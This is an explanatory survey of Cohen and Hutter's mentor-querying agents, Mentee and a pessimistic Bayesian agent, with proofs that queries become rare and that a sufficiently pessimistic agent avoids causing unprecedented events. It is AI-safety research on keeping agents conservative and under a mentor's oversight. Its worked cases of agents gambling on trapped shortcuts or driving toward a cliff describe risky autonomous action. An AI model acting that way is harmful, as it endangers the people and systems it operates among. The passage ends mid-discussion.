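2. By the formula for θ_t, the lesson has an expected gain of at least m³(m + 1)ρ/η. Multiplied by the probability that it takes place, this gives an expected gain of at least m³(m + 1)ρ^(m+1)/η.
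3. Over lessons that do not overlap, these gains cannot add up to more than the entropy of the prior, H.

With w* for the prior weight of the true pair of world-model and mentor-model, it follows that

expected sum of ρ^(m+1) over all time steps ≤ ηH / (m²(m + 1)w*).

The factor w* appears because the limit on information holds only on average over hypotheses, and the true hypothesis may be one of the worst cases. Since the sum is finite, ρ tends to 0 with probability 1 for each m. Very long lessons contribute almost nothing to θ_t, so it tends to 0 too.

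This allows a very slow decline. For ten-step lessons, the condition applies to the eleventh power of ρ, and a contribution that shrinks as t^(−0.1) satisfies it. After a million steps, that contribution is still a quarter of its initial size. The prior weight of the truth, w*, can also be very small. If w* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is about 10³⁰ times as large as it is for a w* near 1. The argument also does not limit the total number of queries.

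Finite entropy is enough for the argument, but expected gains can also vanish without it. Cohen and Hutter work out the case of two levers whose payoff probabilities could be any number between 0 and 1, which gives a continuum of hypotheses. The expected gain from the nth pull of a lever is then of order 1/n. This tends to 0, but the sum of the gains is infinite because specifying a real number exactly takes an infinite amount of information.

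### What the theorems promise

The theorems assume realizability for both the environment and the mentor policy, as well as a *bounded horizon*. Let γ_k be the weight that Mentee gives to the reward at step k, and Γ_t the sum of these weights from step t onwards. The horizon is bounded if, for every ε > 0, there is a number m for which Γ_{t+m}/Γ_t < ε at every t. With γ_k = 0.99^k, 99 percent of the remaining weight always lies in the next 459 steps. With γ_k = 1/k², the same share is spread over about the next 99t steps, so the agent looks further ahead as t grows and the condition fails.

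Under these assumptions, Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1,

- θ_t → 0 (their Theorem 3), and
- lim inf [V_Mentee(h_t) − V_mentor(h_t)] ≥ 0 as t → ∞ (Theorem 4), where both values are those in the true environment, given Mentee's history h_t.

So for any ε > 0, Mentee's value is more than ε below the mentor's at only finitely many steps. It can also exceed the mentor's.

The horizon condition matters only for Theorem 4. Once Mentee expects to learn almost nothing from queries, its predictions of what would follow if the mentor took over for m steps must be nearly right, because otherwise it would expect to learn from watching. Its predictions about its own policy also become accurate, by a classical result on Bayesian forecasting (Blackwell and Dubins, 1962). Mentee always chooses the policy it believes to be best. If the mentor were better by ε infinitely often, Mentee would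 have to misjudge either the mentor's value or its own by at least ε/2 infinitely often, and this has probability 0. But the predictions become accurate only for each fixed m, so if an agent's horizon keeps growing, its predictions might never become accurate over the whole horizon.

Theorem 4 compares the two policies starting from Mentee's current situation, so it holds even if Mentee has just ruined itself. It does not guarantee that Mentee will do as well as a mentor in charge from the beginning.

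### A test on a grid with traps

In an experiment in the journal version, Cohen and colleagues ran Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. Each dispenser was at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

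Mentee was compared with Inq and two other agents, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which are asymptotically optimal in the weaker, average sense. All the agents initially considered each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. They planned six steps ahead with an approximate tree search. Mentee's mentor-models covered every policy that assigns each cell a non-empty set of directions and picks uniformly from that set. There are 15¹⁰⁰ such policies, but Mentee could update its beliefs about each cell separately.

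Mentee averaged more reward over 20 runs than its mentor and all three rivals, which explored until they fell into traps. Cohen and colleagues plot the scores but do not list them. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 percent of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Its query probability fell slowly, and it was slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

The mentor wandered at random, so the experiment shows that Mentee can learn safely from a poor performer and overtake it. It is weaker evidence about Mentee's own caution, because none of the rivals had a mentor or was designed to avoid traps. Mentee's mentor-models also included the true mentor by construction. Its starting beliefs probably helped too, since it gave each unvisited cell a one-in-four chance of carrying a penalty of 30 per step forever, which is enough to keep a reward maximiser out.

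### The risks Mentee takes alone

In other environments, maximising expected reward can lead Mentee into danger. Suppose Mentee knows a route that gives a reward of 0.9 per step. It believes a shortcut has a 99 percent chance of giving 1 per step forever and a 1 percent chance of being a trap that gives 0. Mentee prefers the shortcut because its expected reward is higher, at 0.99 per step.

The query rule may not help here, because θ_t depends on what Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, not on how dangerous its own plan is. If Mentee is certain that the mentor would never take the shortcut, it expects a query to teach it nothing about where the shortcut leads. Kosoy's agent would ask in that situation, since the mentor might refuse the planned action.

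Mentee also draws no conclusion about the world from what the mentor avoids. Its joint belief is always the product of its belief about the world and its belief about the mentor, so the mentor's choice of action changes only its belief about the mentor. It could watch the mentor walk around a pit a thousand times and become sure that the mentor will do so again, without becoming any surer that the pit is dangerous. Kosoy's agent can infer the danger, because each of its hypotheses pairs a world with a mentor. Cohen and his co-authors prove no limit on the risks Mentee takes when it acts alone, because Mentee weighs bad outcomes only by their probability, whereas the pessimistic agent, which has a different query rule, plans for the worst case.

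## The pessimistic agent: why its queries become rare

In the earlier example, Mentee leaves a known route for a shortcut that has a 1 percent chance of being a trap. A designer can make the agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* refuse this gamble by setting its *pessimism level* β, a number between 0 and 1, high enough. With β = 0.99, the agent judges every plan by its worst outcome among world-models that together hold more than 99 percent of the posterior weight. The model without the trap holds exactly 99 percent, so the agent must also consider the model with the trap. The shortcut is worth 0 in that model, so the agent stays on its route. With β = 0.95, the model without the trap is enough by itself, and the agent takes the shortcut.

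An agent that plans like this has little reason to try anything new, so it leaves the exploring to its mentor. It asks for help when the mentor's policy looks better than its own cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for every β below 1, θ_t tends to 0 with probability 1. They show that the agent's own policy ends up at least as good as anything it still believes the mentor could achieve, which removes the reason to ask. Unlike the proof for Mentee, this proof does not rely on a limit to how much the agent can learn, so the prior may have infinite entropy.

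### The plan and the query

The agent has a countable set of world-models and a separate countable set of mentor-models, and gives each model positive prior weight. Both kinds of model may depend on the entire history, so the mentor may tire or learn, which Kosoy's theory excludes. The discount factor γ is fixed and below 1, and values lie between 0 and 1 as before.

At every step, the agent does the following.

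1. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds β. These are its *top models*.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any top model gives. It selects the policy for which this worst-case value is highest, and calls that value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, each in proportion to its posterior weight. It works out the value X of following the drawn mentor-model in the drawn world-model.
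4. It draws a random positive number Z.
5. It queries if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0. Otherwise it takes the action that its selected policy recommends.

In symbols,

Y_t = max over policies π of [min over top models ν of V_ν^π(h_t)],

and θ_t is the probability that X_t > Y_t + Z_t, or 1 if Y_t = 0. Cohen and Hutter call the case Y_t = 0 the *zero condition*.

Steps 1 and 2 reverse the design of an optimistic agent that Sunehag and Hutter defined in 2015. That agent plans for the best of a finite set of world-models, which encourages it to explore. The pessimistic agent takes the minimum over models instead of the maximum, which discourages exploration. Step 3 uses posterior sampling, as Kosoy's agent does. Kosoy's agent takes its plan from the sampled hypothesis, while the pessimistic agent uses the sample only to help decide whether to ask, and draws a new one at each step.

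The random number Z must meet three conditions, and a uniform draw between 0 and 2 meets them all. First, Z must be able to fall below any positive number, so that even a slight advantage for the mentor sometimes leads to a query. Second, Z must never be 0, so that the agent asks less often as that advantage shrinks. Without the noise, an advantage of one in a billion would make the agent ask every time. Third, Z must sometimes exceed 1. Since no value exceeds 1, this guarantees the agent some chance of acting alone whenever Y is positive. The proof needs the agent to act alone sometimes because its predictions about its own policy would otherwise go untested.

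With the uniform draw, the agent queries with probability g/2 when X exceeds Y by g. Its overall query probability is half the average amount by which X exceeds Y, counting negative gaps as 0. This stays below 1/2 whenever Y is positive, so even a new agent acts alone at least half the time, unless every plan it can think of might earn nothing.

### Three world-models and a bold mentor

Suppose γ = 0, so an action's value is its expected next reward. The agent has three world-models, with posterior weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A safe action has value 0.5 in all three. A bold action has value 0.9 in the first, 0.1 in the second and 0 in the third. The agent already knows that its mentor always takes the bold action. Z is uniform between 0 and 2.

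Let β be 0.95. The first world-model's weight does not exceed 0.95, but the first two together hold 0.97, so these two are the top models. The bold action's worst case is 0.1 and the safe action's is 0.5, so Y = 0.5. With probability 0.90, the agent draws the first world-model, in which the mentor's action is worth X = 0.9. It then queries if Z is below 0.4, which has probability 0.2. If it draws either of the other two world-models, X is smaller than Y and it does not query. So θ = 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.18. When the agent does not query, it takes the safe action.

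Now suppose the mentor takes the bold action a few times and the results raise the first weight to 0.96. That exceeds β, so the first world-model is the only top model. The bold action now has a worst case of 0.9, and the agent is willing to take it without the mentor. Since X can never be more than 0.9, θ falls to 0.

A more pessimistic agent with the same evidence keeps asking.

| Posterior weights | β | Top models | Worst case of the bold action | Y | The agent's own choice | θ |
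|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.50 | first | 0.9 | 0.9 | bold | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.95 | first two | 0.1 | 0.5 | safe | 0.18 |
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.99 | all three | 0 | 0.5 | safe | 0.18 |
| 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.95 | first | 0.9 | 0.9 | bold | 0 |
| 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.99 | all three | 0 | 0.5 | safe | 0.192 |
| 0.992, 0.005, 0.003 | 0.99 | first | 0.9 | 0.9 | bold | 0 |

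At β = 0.99, the query probability θ_t rises from 0.18 to 0.192 as the evidence improves, because the agent is more likely to draw the world-model in which the mentor does well but is not yet confident enough to act on that model itself. The probability reaches 0.198 when that model's weight is 0.99, and drops to 0 once the weight exceeds 0.99. So θ_t need not fall steadily, even when the evidence keeps improving.

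Queries can also end because the mentor turns out to be wrong. If the second world-model is true, the mentor's bold actions earn about 0.1 each, and the weights might move to 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. At β = 0.95, the agent still prefers the safe action, but it now queries with probability 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004.

A third outcome occurs if the agent knows that its mentor is timid and always takes the safe action. X is then 0.5 in every world-model and never exceeds Y, so the agent doesn't ask. At β = 0.95 it takes the safe action too. Unless other observations favour the first world-model, nobody finds out that the bold action is worth 0.9. This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee only that the agent will do as well as its mentor.

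### The true model keeps its weight

The example has three hypotheses, but the theorem has to cover infinitely many. The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the true world-model and the true mentor-model are each in the set of models the agent considers. The first step of the proof is to show that the agent's weights on these two true models do not tend to zero.

A true hypothesis can have bad luck, as Kosoy's agent shows when it discards one. Take the earlier pair of world-models in which action a pays 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.5, and let the first be true. Each starts with a weight of 1/2. If a pays, the weight of the truth rises to 0.643, and if it doesn't, the weight falls to 0.167. The inverse of the weight starts at 2 and moves to 1.556 or 6. A payment has a true probability of 0.9, so the average of the new inverse is

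0.9 × 1.556 + 0.1 × 6 = 2,

exactly where it started.

In general, the expected inverse of the truth's weight after the next observation equals its current inverse weight. Let w be the truth's current weight, P(x) the true probability that the next observation is x, and M(x) the weighted average of the probabilities that all the models assign to x. By Bayes' rule, the new inverse weight is M(x)/(w × P(x)). To find its expected value, we multiply by P(x) and sum over x. P(x) cancels, and since the M(x) sum to 1, the result is 1/w.

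A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's wealth in a fair game. A martingale that is never negative converges to a finite limit with probability 1. The inverse weight therefore cannot grow to infinity, so the weight of the truth cannot approach 0. The same holds for the true mentor-model.

By the same martingale argument, the chance that the true world-model's weight ever falls to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in c chance of ever multiplying his wealth by c. If the weight starts at 0.2, there is at most a 1 percent chance that it ever drops to 0.002, however long the agent lives. Because this agent never discards a world-model, the true one can regain weight after early losses.

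However, the true world-model's weight need not tend to 1. Suppose two world-models differ only about a red button, which does nothing in one and ruins the agent in the other. As long as nobody presses the button, they make the same predictions and the ratio of their weights never changes. The true one might stay at 0.04 and the false one at 0.96 forever. An agent with β = 0.95 would then never have the true world-model among its top models. Cohen and Hutter must therefore show that the agent can do well even if its top models are false.

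### The leading models come to agree about what happens

Cohen and Hutter define the distance between a world-model and the truth as the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any future event. A model has *merged* with the truth if this distance tends to 0. In their lemma on the *Merging of Top Opinions*, they prove that the largest distance among the top models at each step tends to 0 with probability 1. The proof has three parts.

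First, Hutter proved in 2009 that each model's predictions either converge to the truth or keep differing from it, in which case the model's weight falls to 0.

Second, the limits of all the weights add up to 1. This is obvious for a finite set, but with infinitely many models the weight could keep moving. For example, if the tenth model held most of the weight at step 10, the eleventh at step 11, and so on, every model's weight would tend to 0 even though the total was 1 at each step. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by setting aside a finite group of models that holds nearly all the prior weight. The remaining models can repeatedly regain a substantial share of the weight only if, together, they keep assigning the actual history a much higher probability than the true model does. That is improbable for the same reason that a gambler rarely multiplies his wealth in a fair game. If the true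 model has a prior weight of 0.001 and the remaining models together have one millionth, the chance that they hold more than a tenth of the posterior infinitely often is at most 1 percent. Enlarging the finite group makes this chance as small as one likes. Cohen and Hutter had not found this lemma in the literature and think it deserves to be better known.

Third, since the limits add up to 1, finitely many models end up holding more than β of the weight. After some time, all the top models come from one fixed finite group, and each model in that group merges with the truth. Because the group is finite, all its models must eventually be close to the truth at the same time. In an infinite group, some models could still be far from the truth at any given time, even if each one eventually merges with it.

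The histories in this argument come from the agent's actual behaviour, including its queries. So the top models become accurate about what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it does, but they may remain wrong about what the red button would do.

The proof also requires accurate predictions about policies that the agent follows only some of the time. Suppose that from certain steps onward, the agent gives every action at least a tenth of the probability that some other policy π gives it. Anything that π would bring about within three steps then has at least a thousandth of that probability under the agent's real behaviour. If the top models were wrong by 0.05 about π over three steps, they would be wrong by at least 0.00005 about what the agent really does. Errors of that size cannot persist, because the models' predictions about the agent's real behaviour converge to the true probabilities.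 Their predictions about π therefore become accurate too, over any fixed number of steps. Rewards more than k steps away contribute at most γ^k to a value, so they have little effect on it when k is large.

### Pushing the mentor's advantage into the future

The main theorem, Theorem 5, concerns every pair of a world-model ν and a mentor-model π that the agent never rules out. If the product of their weights stays above some positive number, then with probability 1

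lim inf [V_μ(pessimistic policy) − V_ν(π)] ≥ 0 as t → ∞,

where μ is the true world. In other words, what the agent's own policy really earns is eventually at least what any surviving pair promises, give or take an amount that shrinks to 0. The pair may be false in both parts.

Cohen and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose that, for some ε > 0 and some surviving pair, the value the pair predicts exceeds the true value of the agent's policy by at least 7ε infinitely often.

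1. The agent's predictions about its own policy are nearly right by then, so its worst-case estimate Y is close to what the policy really earns. If the agent draws the surviving pair, X exceeds Y by more than ε. It has a fixed positive chance of drawing the pair, and Z has a fixed positive chance of being below ε, so the query probability on these steps stays above some positive number.
2. The mentor therefore keeps acting on such steps, and the agent keeps observing what the mentor does. The surviving mentor-model must come to agree with the real mentor there, because otherwise it would lose its weight. So the agent's real behaviour includes the actions of the mentor-model with positive probability, and the top models become accurate about following the mentor-model for one step and then returning to the agent's own policy.
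3. The agent chose its policy because no other has a better worst case. Following the mentor-model for one step and then returning to the agent's policy is therefore no better, apart from small errors. But the surviving world-model still promises a large gain from following the mentor-model for good. These two plans are identical in the first step, so the gain must come later.
4. It follows that, infinitely often, the promised advantage is still more than 2ε after that first step. The agent then has a positive probability of querying a second time in a row, and the same argument covers two steps, then three, and so on.

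Keeping track of the small errors, Cohen and Hutter find that for every number of steps k, rewards more than k steps away must account for at least 3ε of the advantage. But these rewards are worth at most γ^k. If γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, then 0.99^k must be at least 0.03 for every k, but it falls below 0.03 at k = 349. This contradiction shows that the agent cannot have lagged behind the pair infinitely often. The argument would fail with a discount factor of 1, because the agent could then postpone the advantage forever without reducing its value.

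A surviving pair cannot go on predicting more reward than the agent earns. Suppose a false pair has a weight of 0.1 and predicts 0.05 more than Y. With uniform noise, it causes a query about once in 400 steps. At each query, the mentor may act, or the world may respond, in a way the pair did not predict. If neither ever happens, the agent learns enough from the mentor to earn what the pair predicted.

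### From mentor-level reward to rare queries

One pair certainly survives. By the martingale argument, the true world-model and the true mentor-model both keep their weights, so Theorem 5 applies to them. The result is Corollary 6: with probability 1,

lim inf [V_μ(pessimistic policy) − V_μ(mentor)] ≥ 0 as t → ∞.

Mentee has the same guarantee, with the same limitation that the comparison starts from the agent's current situation. The agent can also do better than its mentor, as in Cohen and Hutter's example of a mentor who chooses by tossing a coin.

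Corollary 6 alone does not show that queries become rare, because the agent does not know which pair is true. It compares Y with the value of a randomly drawn pair, and if that pair is false, the value may be far too high. Theorem 5 therefore has to cover false pairs.

Corollary 7 states that θ_t → 0 with probability 1. The proof starts with a finite group of surviving pairs whose weights have limits adding up to more than 0.99. Such a group exists because the limits of all the weights add up to 1. Eventually the agent draws a pair from outside the group less than 1 percent of the time, so those pairs add at most 0.01 to θ_t. For each pair inside the group, Theorem 5 bounds X by what the agent's own policy really earns, plus a vanishing amount. Y approaches what the policy really earns, so the amount by which X can exceed Y shrinks to 0. Because Z is always positive, the probability that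 Z is smaller than this amount also shrinks to 0, and because the group is finite, this happens for all its pairs together. θ_t therefore eventually stays below 0.02. The same reasoning works for any other threshold, as long as the zero condition has stopped occurring.

### Why the rewards need a floor

Under the zero condition, the agent always queries when every plan has a worst case of 0. To ensure that this stops, Cohen and Hutter assume that every actual reward is at least some positive number ε_r, so the true value of the agent's policy is also at least ε_r. Once the top models' predictions about that policy are off by less than ε_r, the policy's worst case is above 0, so Y is positive from then on.

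Kosoy's ruined state violates the assumption because the reward there is 0 forever, which makes the agent's true prospects exactly 0. Whenever the true world-model is among the top models, Y is 0 and the agent queries, even though the mentor cannot help. The query probability might then never fall.

The designer can satisfy the assumption by rescaling the rewards, for instance by replacing each reward r with 0.1 + 0.9r. The ruined state then gives a reward of 0.1. The agent must still believe that a reward of 0 is possible, because the safety theorem depends on this belief. A smaller floor requires more accurate predictions before the proof guarantees an end to the zero condition. With a floor of 0.1 they must be accurate to within 0.1, and with a floor of 0.001 they must be a hundred times more accurate. In the forum post that introduced Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen writes that if the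 designer fails to keep the rewards above the floor, only the performance results break, not the safety results.

### No rate, no total and no bound for all β

Corollary 7 gives no rate, and a useful one probably can't be extracted from the proof of Theorem 5. Take γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 again, and suppose that both members of the surviving pair keep a weight of at least 1/2. With uniform noise, the proof guarantees a query probability of only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.00125 on the relevant steps. The contradiction depends on runs of about 348 such queries, and the guaranteed probability of a run is about 10⁻¹⁰¹⁰. Given infinitely many occasions, even an event this improbable happens infinitely often, which is enough for the proof. The agent may learn far faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

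How quickly queries become rare also depends on the distribution of Z. Suppose the mentor's apparent advantage shrinks as 1/t. With uniform noise, the query probability is 1/(2t), and the expected number of queries over an infinite life is infinite. If the noise instead falls below a small number z with probability z²/2, the query probability is 1/(2t²) and the expected total is finite. The noise may also fall below z with probability 1/(2 + 2 ln(1/z)), in which case the agent would still query on about 3 percent of steps after a million steps. Corollary 7 holds in all three cases. Rohin Shah's comment under the forum post summarises the result as saying that the agent queries its mentor "finitely many times", which is more than the corollary proves.

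The corollary also applies to each β separately, and the number of queries can grow without limit as β approaches 1. Suppose the reward is 0.5 at every step, whatever anyone does. The agent gives the true world-model a prior weight of 1/2 and splits the other half among an infinite series of doomsday models. The nth has a prior weight of 1/(2n(n + 1)), agrees with the truth until step n, and predicts a reward of 0 from then on. At step t, the agent has ruled out the first t − 1 of these models, and the truth has a posterior weight of t/(t + 1). While this weight is at most β, the top models include the one that predicts a reward of 0 from step t, so every plan has a worst case of 0 and the agent queries. It queries exactly β/(1 − β) times before stopping for good, which is 99 times at β = 0.99 and 9,999 times at β = 0.9999. The mentor can teach it nothing in this world, because the agent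 rules out each doomsday model only when the step at which it predicts a reward of 0 has passed.

Cohen expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it starts acting, and is unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to trust. Shah's comment suggests that such an agent may end up always deferring to its mentor. Corollary 7 rules this out for any fixed β below 1 if the agent lives forever, but the doomsday models show that the corollary doesn't rule it out for a lifetime of ten thousand steps.

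One way to obtain a known rate is to schedule exploration independently of the agent's beliefs. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe a later agent that hands control to a mentor on a preset random schedule, and also whenever its predicted value falls too low. They prove that, over the first T steps, the expected number of steps on which the agent trails its best mentor by any fixed margin grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3). They note that the 2020 agent has no such convergence rate. One obstacle is that, under a prior over all computer programs, confidence that rewards will *never* turn bad can grow more slowly than any computable function. Ebtekar and Cohen avoid this by relying on predictions about the near future, which usually become reliable much sooner.

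At first, the schedule assigns many steps to mentors. When the agent is acting alone at step t, it starts a period under a mentor with probability t^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, after a million steps, the agent acts alone for about 100 steps at a time and then follows a mentor for 230. The schedule alone thus assigns mentors about 70 percent of the steps after a million steps, 26 percent after a billion and 4 percent after a trillion.

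## The pessimistic agent: how it avoids unrecoverable events, and what this costs in queries

The pessimistic agent's queries become rare for every pessimism level β below 1, so the designer can choose β with safety in mind. Cohen and Hutter prove that the closer β is to 1, the less likely the agent is ever to cause, by its own choice of action, something that has never happened before. The designer doesn't need to define a disaster or know how to recognise one. But the values of β that make this guarantee strong can keep the agent asking for help for longer than any real machine will run.

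### What Theorem 11 promises

An *event* E is a set of histories that end in an action. It happens at step t if the history up to and including the action at t belongs to the set. "Someone presses the red button" is an event, and so is "someone presses the red button while the reactor is running". An event is *unprecedented* if it has not yet happened in the agent's lifetime.

Theorem 11 states that, with probability at least

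1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)),

the following holds at every step of the agent's life: if E is still unprecedented, it does not happen at that step unless the mentor chooses the action.

Here μ is the true environment and w(μ) is its prior weight. The constant c_E is w(μ_E)/w(μ), where μ_E is a world-model that agrees with μ until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. The product c_E × w(μ) is therefore w(μ_E), so the risk is at most (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

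Suppose the truth has a prior weight of 0.6, E is pressing the red button, and μ_E has a prior weight of 0.03. At β = 0.95, the bound on the risk is 0.05/0.03, which is useless because it is above 1. At β = 0.9997, the bound is 0.0003/0.03, or 1 percent. This bound holds from the first step, whereas the result about queries holds only in the limit.

### Why the agent leaves the button alone

The proof rests on the fact that no evidence can refute μ_E before E happens.

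1. As long as E is unprecedented, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything that occurs. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the weight of μ_E stays at c_E times the weight of μ.
2. The agent's top models hold more than β of the weight, so all the other models together hold less than 1 − β. If μ_E alone has more than 1 − β, it must be among the top models.
3. While μ_E is a top model, any plan that starts by causing E has a worst-case value of 0. If another plan has a positive worst case, the agent prefers that plan. If no plan does, the zero condition applies and the agent queries.

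So the agent can cause E only if the weight of μ_E drops to 1 − β or less, which happens only if the truth's weight drops to (1 − β)/c_E. By the previous section's gambler argument (Doob's inequality), the truth's weight has at most a 1/c chance of falling to 1/c of its starting value, whatever policy produces the actions. Setting c = c_E × w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the theorem. In the example with β = 0.9997, the truth's weight would have to fall from 0.6 to 0.006, which has at most a 1 percent chance of happening.

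The risks from different events do not accumulate, because they all arise from the same unlucky outcome. At β = 0.9997, a single 99 percent guarantee covers every event whose μ_E has a prior weight of at least 0.03.

The agent also has no reason to work towards E over many steps. Cohen and Hutter call an event *possibly instrumentally useful* if some plan can cause it and still have positive value when it does. Their Corollary 14 states that, with the same probability as in Theorem 11, no unprecedented E is possibly instrumentally useful under the agent's worst-case measure.

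### Which events the agent can guard against

The argument requires μ_E to be one of the agent's hypotheses. To ensure this, Cohen and Hutter let the agent consider every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and they assume that the true model is among them. A program for μ_E runs the true model and also checks at each step whether E has happened. After t steps it has made t checks, so each check may take at most 1/t of the time that the limit allows. If the limit can be any polynomial in t, the agent can guard against any event that a program can check in polynomial time, because t such checks still take polynomial time in total.

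The designer does not have to know which event matters. According to Cohen's forum post about the agent, an upper bound on the computational complexity of the bad outcome is enough. This is true for choosing the hypotheses, but to choose β the designer also needs a lower bound on the prior weight of μ_E. That requires some idea of how long a description of the disaster would be and how much weight the true environment has.

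Delayed effects are harder to cover because, in the theorem, an agent "causes" E only if it chooses the action at the step where E happens. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent drives a car. It can stay in a yard for a reward of 0.5 per step, or enter a one-way ramp that gives a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps and ends at a cliff. Let E be the car going over the edge. In μ_E, the ramp is worth 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, and the yard is worth 0.5. If no other top model gives the ramp a lower value, the agent enters it. At the edge, every available action takes the car over, so every plan has a worst case of 0 and the agent queries. The mentor then chooses the action that takes the car over, so the agent has not caused E in the theorem's sense and the guarantee still holds.

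Cohen's remedy is to treat taking an action that will *eventually* cause E, with at least some probability p, as an event itself. That event happens when the car enters the ramp, so the zero-reward model for that event makes the ramp worthless from the start. This is why Cohen's example of a catastrophe is "Everyone is probably about to be dead" and not the deaths themselves. But checking for such an event requires forecasting the action's consequences, which may take more computation than the agent's world-models are allowed. The event probably also takes a longer description, so c_E is smaller and β must be higher.

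In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) describes the result as covering any novel event that a mentor would never cause. The mentor must avoid causing the event in every situation the agent might create, and no mentor can meet that condition at the end of the ramp.

### Actions the mentor would never take

This difficulty does not arise when E is the event "the action just taken is one that the mentor had no chance of taking", because the mentor cannot cause E. By Theorem 11, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes E before the mentor does, so E probably never happens. Corollary 12, which Cohen and Hutter title "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", states that as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take approaches 1.

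The corollary also requires that a program can check for E within the resource limits. For a human mentor, the program would have to work out which actions that person would never take in each situation. Nobody knows how long such a program would be, so nobody knows how high β would have to be.

"Never" also means with a probability of exactly zero. If a pilot has a one-in-a-million chance of pulling the wrong lever, the corollary does not limit how often the agent pulls it. Kosoy's condition on her mentor also depends on whether a probability is exactly zero or merely tiny.

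### The mentor as the source of precedents

The first time an event covered by the theorem happens, the mentor has to be the one who causes it. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, illustrated this in 2020 with an agent that will probably never push a big red button unless it has seen the mentor push it.

Once the mentor has pushed the button, the agent may push it too. The real reward stays above zero, which refutes μ_E, so the theorem no longer applies to that event. If the mentor pushed the button only while the reactor was off, pushing it while the reactor is running is a narrower event that is still unprecedented, and it has its own zero-reward model. But that model has a longer description, and the agent may not be pessimistic enough to consider it. How far the agent generalises from a precedent therefore depends on β.

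The events the agent avoids can also be harmless or beneficial. For example, the agent will probably not be the first to cause an explosion, or to cure a disease if the program that checks for the cure is equally short. As the designer raises β, the agent gives up both good and bad new events, generally starting with the simplest to describe.

Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether the pessimistic agent might become a copy of its mentor as β approaches 1, but they found a counterexample. The mentor chooses between two actions, heads and tails, by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. With probability 1, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is (Theorem 15).

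The proof uses the earlier results that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its queries become rare. From some point on, the discounted value of the agent's actual rewards must stay above 3/4 or only just below it. Suppose the agent has just chosen tails and from then on chooses heads no more often than tails. The best it can do is alternate, tails first, which has a value of 1/2 + γ/(2(1 + γ)). With γ = 0.9 this is about 0.737, which is too low. After each tails, the agent must therefore soon choose heads more often than tails, which raises the long-run share of heads above one half.

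Imagine an observer trying to tell whether the choices come from a fair coin or from one slightly biased towards heads. If the observer starts with even odds and the mentor makes every choice, the chance that the observer ever becomes 99 percent sure of the bias is at most 1 in 99, by Doob's inequality. Under the pessimistic agent, the observer becomes that sure with probability 1.

This is compatible with Theorem 11, because the mentor can make the choice that convinces the observer. "The observer becomes 99 percent sure" is at first an unprecedented event that a short program can check, so for β close enough to 1, the agent probably does not make that choice itself. But at some point the observer is almost convinced, the agent queries, and the mentor's fair coin lands heads, which convinces the observer. The event then has a precedent and no longer stops the agent from acting.

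### How close to 1 must β be?

To keep the risk at or below 1 percent, Theorem 11 requires 1 − β to be no more than 0.01 × c_E × w(μ). Suppose the designer gives each world-model a prior weight of 2 to the power −L, where L is the length in bits of the program that runs it. If the true world-model's program is 100 bits long, w(μ) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If checking for E adds 20 bits, c_E is 2⁻²⁰. Then 1 − β must be at most about 7.5 × 10⁻³⁹.

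Cohen and Hutter consider w(μ) less of a problem than it looks. The mentor could choose all the actions for an initial period, and the agent could then use its posterior as its new prior. If this raises the weight of the truth to one half, 1 − β can be about 4.8 × 10⁻⁹, which is 2⁹⁹ times as large as under the original prior.

The agent queries the mentor at every step of this initial period. It needs about 100 queries if each answer doubles the odds of the true hypothesis against the alternatives, and about 100,000 if doubling the odds takes a thousand answers.

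The period may also fail to raise the true model's weight to one half, however long it lasts. Observing the mentor cannot distinguish the true model from models that differ from it only after events the mentor never causes, and μ_E is one of these. If these models together start with three times the true model's weight, that weight can never rise above one quarter.

The period does not change c_E either, which depends on how hard E is to describe. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text.

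| Weight of the truth at the start | Extra bits needed to check for E | Largest 1 − β for a 1 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 20 | 7.5 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| 1/2 | 20 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1/2 | 100 | 3.9 × 10⁻³³ |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻³⁰⁴ |

A thousand bits is about 125 characters. A program that recognises when everyone has died might need far more, or less if the world-model already represents people and the program can refer to them. The table gives the values the theorem requires. A lower β might be equally safe in practice, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

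### Two limits that pull apart

The guarantee about queries holds for a fixed β as time goes on, while the safety guarantee improves as β approaches 1. A designer who wants both therefore needs to know how many queries a given β requires.

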